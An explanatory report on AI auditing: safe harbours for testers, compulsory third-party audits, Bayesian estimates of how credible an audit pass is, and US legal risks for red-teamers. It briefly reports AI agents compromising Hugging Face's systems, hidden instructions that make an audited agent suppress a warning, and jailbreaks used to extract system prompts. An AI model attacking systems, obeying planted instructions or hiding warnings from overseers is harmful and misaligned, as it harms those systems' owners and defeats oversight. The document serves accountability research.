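# Legal protection for AI auditors and compulsory third-party AI audits: designing them and judging whether they make audit claims credible

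## Background: what an AI audit is and why its claims may be doubted

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, that ends in a report on how far the system or company meets some standard. Outsiders want these reports because companies keep private most of the information needed to judge a system, such as how they trained it and what their own tests found. A report helps outsiders only if they have reason to believe it. Governments have two tools for giving them that reason. They can protect people who audit or test AI systems from lawsuits and other reprisals, through what is often called a "safe harbour", and they can make independent audits compulsory.

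On 12 January 2021 HireVue, an American company that sells interview and assessment software to employers, published the results of an audit of its algorithms by a firm it had hired, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). In its press release HireVue (2021) quoted the auditor's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA (2021) concluded, among other things, that the models behind HireVue's ready-made tests accurately predict the scores that trained human reviewers would have given a candidate, or that the candidate would have earned in psychometric tests, while upholding fair hiring standards. It described the audit as an extended conversation that began with background documents from HireVue and went on to interviews with stakeholders.

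Several technology magazines soon accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit in its announcement. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA had examined one hiring test for early-career candidates, not HireVue's whole process for evaluating people. HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report public.

An employer who read only the quoted sentence could not have told which product it covered, or whether HireVue would have published a less favourable result, though nothing in that exchange shows that ORCAA was wrong. The sentence is an audit claim, which is either a statement in an audit report or a developer's statement that it passed an audit. Outsiders must decide whether to believe such claims, and the risk for them is a false pass, meaning a favourable report on a system or developer that falls short of the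 standard.

### Kinds of audit

In an internal audit, a developer's own staff check its work. In a second-party audit, the customer checks the system, as when a hospital tests a diagnostic program before buying it. In a third-party audit, a body that neither builds nor buys the system examines it against a stated standard and writes a report. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, however, count a contractor as a second party in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) and keep "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer, so an audit by an outside firm that the developer hires can be called either.

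The dispute over labels reflects a real difference in position between hired auditors and independent testers. A hired auditor is a third party that works under contract with the developer, usually for pay, and has agreed access. An independent tester is a researcher, journalist or security specialist who examines a system without being hired by its developer, and who mostly has access only to the public product. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers who open their files typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

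Audits also differ in what the auditors assess. In a compliance audit, they ask whether the developer did what the law and its own published rules require. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, usually publish their own rules in a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In an adequacy assessment, auditors ask whether the developer's rules and safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. A developer that follows its framework can pass every compliance audit even if the framework is weak.

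One outside review comes close to an adequacy assessment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined that argument using some non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's judgment was about the argument, so the risk may still have been low. A compliance auditor who checked only that Anthropic had published the report would have found no problem.

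People often use "audit" loosely to mean an evaluation, in which researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An auditor may use evaluations but also needs a standard to judge the results against. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, also told NPR that it is difficult to make sure evaluation results reveal much about a model outside the settings in which evaluators tested it.

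### Why outsiders doubt audit claims

A weak test can mislead an honest auditor, but much of the doubt about audit claims comes from the audited company's power over the people who check it.

The developer generally chooses its auditor and, in the ordinary commercial arrangement, also pays it, so an auditor known for strictness can expect to lose work to a more lenient one. Who pays is less settled in AI than in accountancy, because the best-known AI evaluators are mostly nonprofits, and in October 2026 it was still an open question who should fund them, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, has been able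 to approve the selection of outside reviewers, though Anthropic still selects them. A developer may also refuse an examiner. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

At a New York City Council hearing covered in ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026), the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked four AI companies to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by third parties they had not selected. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. Still, a company that chooses its reviewer can get an unfavourable review. METR published its unfavourable review of Anthropic's argument after Anthropic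 had given it the non-public material.

The developer also controls what the auditor sees. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. If they had missed the gaps, they would have based their conclusions on partial evidence, and readers of the report would have had little way of knowing.

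OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, disagree about how much OpenAI has let Apollo examine. On 16 November, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining training, evaluations and internal use. Within three weeks its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI took the whole scope to mean part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance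 de la auditoría* (2026), so an outsider cannot tell who is right. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, which will at least let readers discount its findings where those limits warrant it.

Developers can also control how a report is worded. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. After OpenAI had redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. This is troubling because the pressure affected two organisations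 that wanted to be frank.

Independent testers could make up for some of this, since somebody with an ordinary account may find a fault that a hired auditor missed. But a developer can close that account, or bring a legal claim against a tester who broke its terms of use. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers facing AI auditors. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group concerned with security research, said that existing protections cover security testing but do not explicitly extend to tests for bias, discrimination or harmful output. Geiger added that real examples of research the law had deterred would be very helpful in arguing for change, which suggests that advocates had few of them at the time.

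Since then the complaint has spread to people inside the companies. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive company information, CNBC reported. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation and other conditions for outside evaluation. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, if people who could contradict a favourable audit report have reason to keep quiet, their silence is weak evidence that the report is sound.

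### Three protections with one name

People who draft remedies often reach for a "safe harbour", and they use the phrase for three different protections.

A safe harbour for testers is a promise or law that good-faith testing within set rules will not lead to lawsuits, prosecution or loss of an account. Software companies give such promises alongside bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

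Auditor immunity is legal protection for hired auditors against lawsuits by people harmed by a system the auditors assessed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would grant licensed auditors broad immunity of this kind, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill calls these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs), a term that generally means private auditors that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI developers or systems.

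A developer safe harbour is legal protection that a developer earns by passing an audit. An early version of SB 813, a California bill on AI auditors, would have strengthened a developer's position in injury lawsuits if a state-designated private body had certified its system.

A law creating "a safe harbour for AI auditing" could provide any of these protections, and they affect the credibility of audit claims differently. Protecting testers adds people who can expose a false pass. Immunity for auditors may draw more firms into auditing, but it removes one penalty for careless work, a lawsuit by the injured person. A safe harbour for developers makes a favourable report more valuable to them, which gives them more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want targeted protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices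 and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

### Where the two tools come from

The idea of protecting testers comes from software security, where researchers who probe other people's systems have long risked legal threats. The industry gradually built reporting channels, legal protections and bounties for them. General-purpose AI had nothing comparable when the Stanford workshop met. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who once tested software for a living, told the workshop it was unclear whom a researcher should inform about a flaw in a model that many other companies build on.

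Meanwhile, academics and journalists were auditing algorithms from outside, often hiring software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a case study of a tool for screening job candidates, called for independent algorithm audits to ensure technical correctness and social accountability, and noted that few companies had done this openly.

Company accounting offers an older model of compulsory audits. American law had required outside audits of publicly traded companies since the 1930s, and Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, signed off on the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by adding supervision of the auditors to the existing audit requirement. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies and barred them from selling many other services to the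 clients they audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 advocacy article from Transparency Coalition, cites the ruin of Arthur Andersen as evidence that auditors risk their reputation. But the case also suggests that this risk may not be enough to ensure a sound audit, because Andersen signed anyway.

Researchers began to sketch an outside audit system for AI around 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors listed third-party auditing among the ways developers could make claims that others can verify. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits were unlikely to bring accountability unless the institutions around them were carefully designed. Costanza-Chock and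 colleagues recommended the same year that the law require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. By January 2026 little of this existed for frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues judged that AI systems still faced less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Where things stand in December 2026

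- New York City: since 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools.
- European Union: since 2023 the Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.
- Illinois: on 6 July 2026 the governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explained; the duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
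- US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, went to House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
- California: in 2026 the state enacted SB 813, on standards for IVOs, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.
- White House: six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

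## How to work out what an audit report is worth

Each of these laws and schemes will eventually produce statements that a developer passed an audit. Such a statement is evidence that the developer meets the auditor's standard only to the extent that developers who meet it pass more often than those who don't. If both pass equally often, a reader learns nothing from a pass, however long the report is.

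Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. The chance that a developer that passed is sound equals the share of all developers that are sound and pass, divided by the share of all developers that pass. In symbols, let *b* be the reader's belief before the audit that the developer is sound, *s* the chance that a sound developer passes, and *u* the chance that an unsound one passes. Then:

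P(sound | pass) = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × u)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a developer is sound before seeing the audit, and that sound developers pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such developers, 700 are sound and 665 of those pass. A lax auditor who passes 80% of the 300 unsound developers adds 240 false passes. Of the 905 passes, 665 are deserved, so a pass raises the reader's confidence from 70% to 73%. A strict auditor who passes only 20% of unsound developers adds 60 false passes, and a pass then raises the reader's confidence to 92%.

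How much a pass should change a reader's confidence that a developer is sound depends on the ratio of *s* to *u*, which is about 1.2 for the lax auditor and 4.75 for the strict one. A more suspicious reader who starts at 0.30 ends at 0.34 after a lax pass and 0.67 after a strict one, so two people can reasonably disagree after reading the same report. The lax auditor's failures are rare but more informative than its passes. It fails 35 sound developers and 60 unsound ones, so a failure lowers a reader's confidence from 0.70 to 0.37.

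Readers need to know both an auditor's sensitivity (the share of real faults they catch) and their specificity (the share of faultless cases they clear). An auditor who failed everybody would catch every unsound developer, but their verdicts would be useless because every sound developer would fail too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) says auditors should report the two rates "together or not at all".

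### Where false passes come from

An auditor can give a false pass by missing a fault or by finding it and not reporting it. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who study audits of AI agents, multiply the chance that the auditor finds a fault by the chance that the auditor reports it, and by a factor for whether the records could have shown the fault. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm paid by the developer 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party 100%. Their results show only what follows from these assumed rates.

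By the same reasoning, the false-pass rate *u* for a developer with one disqualifying fault is one minus the product of the catch rate and the reporting rate. An auditor who catches the fault 89% of the time and reports 90% of what it catches has a false-pass rate of about 20%. An auditor who never misses the fault but reports it only 60% of the time passes 40% of unsound developers, and greater skill cannot lower that figure. A pass from this second auditor is worth 0.85. In the Hugging Face investigation, the missing transcripts could have lowered the catch rate, and the investigators' worry about deterring developers from inviting them again could have affected the reporting rate.

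A developer may also be able to influence the verdict. If it can turn any result into a pass one time in four, the strict auditor's false-pass rate doubles to 40% and the credibility of a pass drops from 0.92 to 0.85. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses a sender who commissions a study to persuade a reader and has some chance of influencing the report. A higher chance of influence can leave the reader better off, because a distrusted sender may have to commission a more revealing study. The sender's own gains can also collapse suddenly as that chance rises, which would give a developer a reason to sign away its influence. But the result assumes that readers know how likely influence is, and readers of AI audits seldom see the contract.

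### What independent testers add

If independent testers expose half of all false passes and every sound pass survives their scrutiny, the lax auditor's 240 false passes fall to 120. The probability that an unchallenged pass is sound then rises from 0.73 to 0.85, although the auditor is no stricter. To match the strict auditor's 0.92, testers would have to expose three in four of the lax auditor's false passes. Testers add less when the auditor is already strict, because exposing half of its false passes raises the probability only from 0.92 to 0.96.

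This gain depends on testers being free to speak. If they keep quiet for fear of losing their accounts, an unchallenged pass is worth 0.73 again.

Testers also have to look where the auditor did not. Passes from two lax auditors raise a reader's confidence to 0.77 if their mistakes are unrelated, but it stays at 0.73 if the second auditor repeats the first one's mistakes. This matters more as auditors use AI to do the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much evidence as two independent votes. Their own model of auditing includes faults that the developer missed, in which hidden instructions make the developer's agent suppress a warning. An outside firm whose auditing agent runs on the developer's model family reveals 8.9% of these faults. A firm that uses different technology and tamper-evident records reveals 77.3%,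 and having a regulator appoint that firm raises the figure only to 85.9%.

The assumption that sound passes survive testing is optimistic. If testers wrongly discredited one sound pass in ten, an unchallenged pass would still be worth 0.83, so readers would hardly notice. The harm would fall on the 66 or so sound developers that lost a pass they had earned.

### When developers choose whether to take part

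So far we have assumed that every developer is audited. Suppose instead that ten developers, seven of them sound, can choose whether to be audited. Six sound developers and one unsound one commission audits and publish favourable reports, so the probability that a published report is right is 6/7, or about 0.86. Only one of the three developers that publish nothing is sound, so silence is evidence that a developer is unsound.

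Suppose a law then makes all ten undergo a lax audit, and all ten pass. Seven of the ten are sound, so a reader learns nothing from a pass beyond the 70% starting point. The law also removes the information a reader could get from a developer's choice of whether to be audited. Economists have looked for this loss in the accounts of private companies under voluntary and compulsory audits. With the strict auditor, compulsory audits work better than voluntary ones. About seven developers pass, and about 92% of those are sound, compared with only about one in eight of those that fail.

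The voluntary figure of 0.86 holds only while unsound developers stay away, and they have little reason to stay away from an auditor who passes nearly everyone. Developers may also choose which results to show. If an unsound developer can try three strict auditors whose verdicts are independent, it has a 49% chance of at least one pass. If every developer can do this and publish only the passes, a strict pass is worth 0.83. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of quality ratings, reports the same result from the theory of credit ratings, where shopping around can bias the published ratings even if every agency is unbiased. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which an informed sender chose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, and the results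 matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

### When silence is bad news

There is a well-known argument that none of this needs a law. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), the economist Sanford Grossman imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and discloses the exact number, even with no competitors.

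The soundest AI developer would publish an audit to set itself apart, the next soundest would follow to avoid being lumped with the rest, and so on until only the worst was silent. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in 1981. His *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) opens with an example close to the AI case, in which a firm's officers present an investor with an audited financial statement, a forecast reviewed by the firm's bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A sensible investor also asks what the officers left out. If readers always asked this, voluntary audits would be enough, and compulsory audits would waste money.

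The argument needs strong assumptions, and Dranove and Jin list eight. Several are doubtful for AI audits:

- Disclosure costs nothing. If it is expensive, only developers above some level of quality disclose, and the silent group contains decent ones. Where cost is the only obstacle, theory suggests that compelling everyone to disclose is excessive.
- The seller knows its own quality. A developer that has never looked for a fault has nothing to hide. A duty to publish findings can even discourage looking, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects.
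- Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion. Restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulators made them disclose.
- Quality has one dimension. A developer may be good at stopping misuse and poor at protecting its models from theft.

All the companies in an industry can also stay silent if any disclosure would alarm their customers. Cigarette makers stayed silent about long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

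Evidence from AI companies fits the exceptions better than the rule. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, all scored in the middle. The researchers infer that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had also revised their indicators and added companies, so growing secrecy may not explain the whole drop. Only some companies let outside evaluators examine models before release.

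A mediocre compulsory audit could make matters worse if developers that pass it publish less of their own testing. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports a similar effect in a laboratory experiment. People disclosed less when a public signal about them was favourable, and others then read their silence more kindly. The damage was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, good enough to shift beliefs but too noisy to replace what people had stopped disclosing.

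Rule-makers can help readers interpret the absence of a published audit report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a contract clause that lets the developer block publication of an evaluator's findings but still requires disclosure of the engagement's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that a report existed but had not been published.

The form of the verdict also affects who takes part. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a certifier who publishes only "pass" can inform the public better than one who publishes exact scores, because sellers who would not pay to advertise a middling score will apply for a pass. This favours simple verdicts in voluntary schemes. Where the law compels everyone to take part, this reason no longer applies, and finer grades should be better.

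### Which number each policy tool changes

| Tool | Number it changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for testers | Raises the share of false passes exposed | Careless testers discredit sound developers |
| Auditor immunity | Can raise both *s* and *u*, since the auditor has less to fear from a doubtful pass | Lawsuits no longer punish careless passes |
| Developer safe harbour | Changes who seeks an audit, and may raise *u* | Unsound developers gain more from finding a lenient auditor |
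| Compulsory audits | Bring in every developer, and may raise *b* | *u* stays where it was, and the information in silence is lost |
| Supervising auditors, or taking their choice and pay away from developers | Lowers *u* by raising the reporting rate | The supervisor may itself be weak |
| Access rights | Lower *u* by raising the catch rate | Auditors see more but may be unable to publish it |
| A duty to publish results | Stops developers from showing only their passes | Developers may look for fewer faults |

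Audits may also raise *b*. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. If an audit duty raised the share of sound developers from 0.70 to 0.80, the public would be safer, even though a pass from a lax auditor would still raise a reader's confidence by only about three points. But a lax auditor gives developers little reason to improve, so this benefit depends partly on *u*. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested whether changing auditors' incentives makes their reports more truthful.

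### Raised trust and deserved trust

An audit report raises trust when people believe a developer more after reading it, and that trust is deserved when their belief matches what the evidence supports. Someone who becomes 95% sure after seeing a pass from the lax auditor has gained 25 points of trust, but the audit justifies only three. A publicity campaign could raise trust that much without changing any number in the formula. The opposite mistake is to stay at 70% after a pass from the strict auditor, when 92% is warranted. Careful developers then go unrewarded.

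Brundage and colleagues aim for "justified confidence" and propose four assurance levels to tell readers how much the auditor took on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level and regard the top two as not yet feasible. Such a label would help a reader estimate *u*, but readers do not always use a warning well. Dranove and Jin cite research finding that people discount advice too little when they learn that the adviser has a conflict of interest, and that the adviser may then feel free to exaggerate. Readers could therefore trust an audit report too much even when it states that the developer paid for it.

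Public trust in auditing can also fall even as passes become more reliable. If testers expose 120 of the lax auditor's 240 false passes, the public will hear about 120 bad audits and may well think less of auditing, even though the remaining passes are now worth 0.85.

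## Which laws and contract terms put auditors and testers at risk

Independent testers make an audit report more credible only if they can publish what they find, and several laws and contracts limit their freedom to do so. The table lists the main risks under American law, which governs most frontier developers. Prison terms are the federal maximums for a first offence.

| Risk | What triggers it | Who can act | Penalty | Who is more exposed |
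|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Entering a computer, or part of one, without authorisation | Federal prosecutors; anyone with a loss of $5,000 or more in a year | One year in prison, five if aggravated; damages and court orders | Testers, especially after a ban; auditors who exceed their agreed access |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), section 1201 | Bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Anyone injured; prosecutors, if the act was wilful and for profit | $200 to $2,500 per act, or actual losses; five years in prison | Testers |
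| Terms of service | Forbidden prompts, automated collection, fake accounts | The company | Loss of the account; contract damages | Testers |
| Copyright | Copying protected text or images that a model reproduces | The copyright owner | Actual losses, or $750 to $150,000 per work | Both |
| Trade secrets | Obtaining a secret by improper means, or revealing it in breach of a duty | The owner; federal prosecutors | Damages and court orders; ten years in prison | Auditors |
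| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing what the contract protects | The developer | Damages, court orders, loss of future work | Auditors |
| Defamation | Publishing a false and damaging statement of fact | The company or person criticised | Damages | Both |
| Illegal material | Generating or keeping it, even in a test | Prosecutors | For sexual images of children, 10 to 20 years in prison for possession | Both |

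An independent tester usually gets access to a system as a customer and then breaks the terms of service by testing it. A hired auditor has the developer's permission, so most of the legal risk comes from the contract that grants it. People whom an audited system later harms may also sue the hired auditor.

### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted. If it did, a researcher who broke a hiring site's terms by creating a fake applicant to test it for bias was committing a federal crime.

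Academics who planned such tests sued the government. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial judge held that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were not criminal. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant with a valid login had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him even though his reason for the search was improper. A person breaks that part of the Act only by entering files or databases that are off limits to them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can put an area off limits or whether a contract can too.

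A tester who types forbidden prompts into a chatbot from a valid account therefore has a good but not certain defence. Hired auditors should be more careful than *Van Buren*'s narrow result suggests, because the Act still prohibits an auditor with a login for one set of files from getting into another set that the developer has closed to them.

A tester who returns to a platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter runs a much greater legal risk than one who has only broken a usage rule. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access and that continuing after such a letter is unauthorised access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

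The same court again read the Act narrowly on 4 August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They left open other claims, including breach of terms of service, as the law firm Cooley explained in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling helps companies that make agents more than people who test with them, because on the court's reasoning a tester who sends an agent into someone else's system would be the person who accessed it.

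In May 2022 the U.S. Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw while taking care to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. Under the policy, breaking an access restriction in terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. But someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names cannot be sure that this counts as looking for a security flaw.

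The policy does not stop a developer from suing. It governs only which cases federal prosecutors bring, and the Justice Department cannot cancel the right to sue that Congress gave private parties under the CFAA. Researchers therefore cannot treat the policy as a firm assurance against liability, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it.

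### Technical locks and the Copyright Office

Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits people from bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, may exempt particular uses. AI researchers asked for an exemption covering tests for bias and other harmful output. In October 2024 the Librarian refused, because the head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights, had concluded that section 1201 probably does not apply to what the researchers do. The reasoning, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), covers three common techniques:

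- Opening a new account after a ban. A login system is a genuine lock, but someone who enters valid details has not bypassed it, and most trial courts that have considered the point agree.
- Getting round limits on how fast a user may send prompts. Such limits do not lock the system, and a researcher who spaces out queries is obeying them.
- Using a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to obtain an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. The system processes it like any other prompt, and countless other prompts pass the same safeguards.

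The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency the Office consults on these requests, agreed with the Register about accounts and speed limits. It disagreed about using jailbreaks to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions written by its developer. A court could side with the NTIA, since the Register's reading does not bind judges. The Register also worried that an exemption could harm testers by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

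Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, welcomed the reasoning because a tester threatened under section 1201 can now cite it. But they pointed out that breaking encryption for non-security research probably remains illegal.

In the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on 28 October 2026 to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The proposed renewals include the exemption for good-faith security research. The Office grouped the remaining requests into ten classes. Supporters of new exemptions must comment by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. Any new exemption would apply from October 2027.

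A tester who opens a new account after a ban therefore probably does not violate section 1201, but may violate the CFAA if the developer has told them in writing to stay out.

### Terms of service and account bans

Most of what testers do to find faults in a model breaks its developer's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

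The best-documented suspension is that of Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned Southen's account and two more he opened afterward, keeping his subscription fees each time. He finished and published the work anyway. Midjourney rewrote its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to infringe copyright, but the Copyright Office found no sign that the company had pursued him.

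Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security research such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

A banned tester may find it hard to challenge the ban in court. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account (Konnath 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). The court relied on Section 230, a law that protects online services when they act as publishers. An AI developer is in a different business and might not get the same protection for closing a tester's account.

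Facebook's dispute with New York University's Ad Observatory shows that a company can hinder research without suing. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, citing a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the Commission replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest. The project's leader, Laura Edelson, said the ban had also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project.

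Companies sometimes sue. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. CCDH had used the site's own search tool to collect 9,615 public posts by ten users, in breach of a ban on automated collection. X blamed the reports for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

Judge Charles Breyer threw the case out in March 2024. He held that CCDH could not have foreseen such losses when it accepted the terms in 2019, and that X's spending on an investigation was not the technological harm that the CFAA requires. He concluded that X had sued to punish CCDH for its speech. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, reports that Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of X's appeal when they heard it on 30 September 2026. By then CCDH had been defending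 itself for three years over posts that anyone could read.

AI testers should not rely too heavily on this ruling. Judge Breyer stressed that the collection was small and did no harm to X's systems, and the law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* (2024) that it "felt like a one-off". An automated test can send a model many prompts, and answering them costs the developer money, so the developer could prove a direct loss more easily than X could. Commercial data collectors have already lost on contract claims. In 2022 hiQ, a company that gathered public LinkedIn profiles, won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but then accepted a $500,000 judgment, partly for breaking LinkedIn's user agreement.

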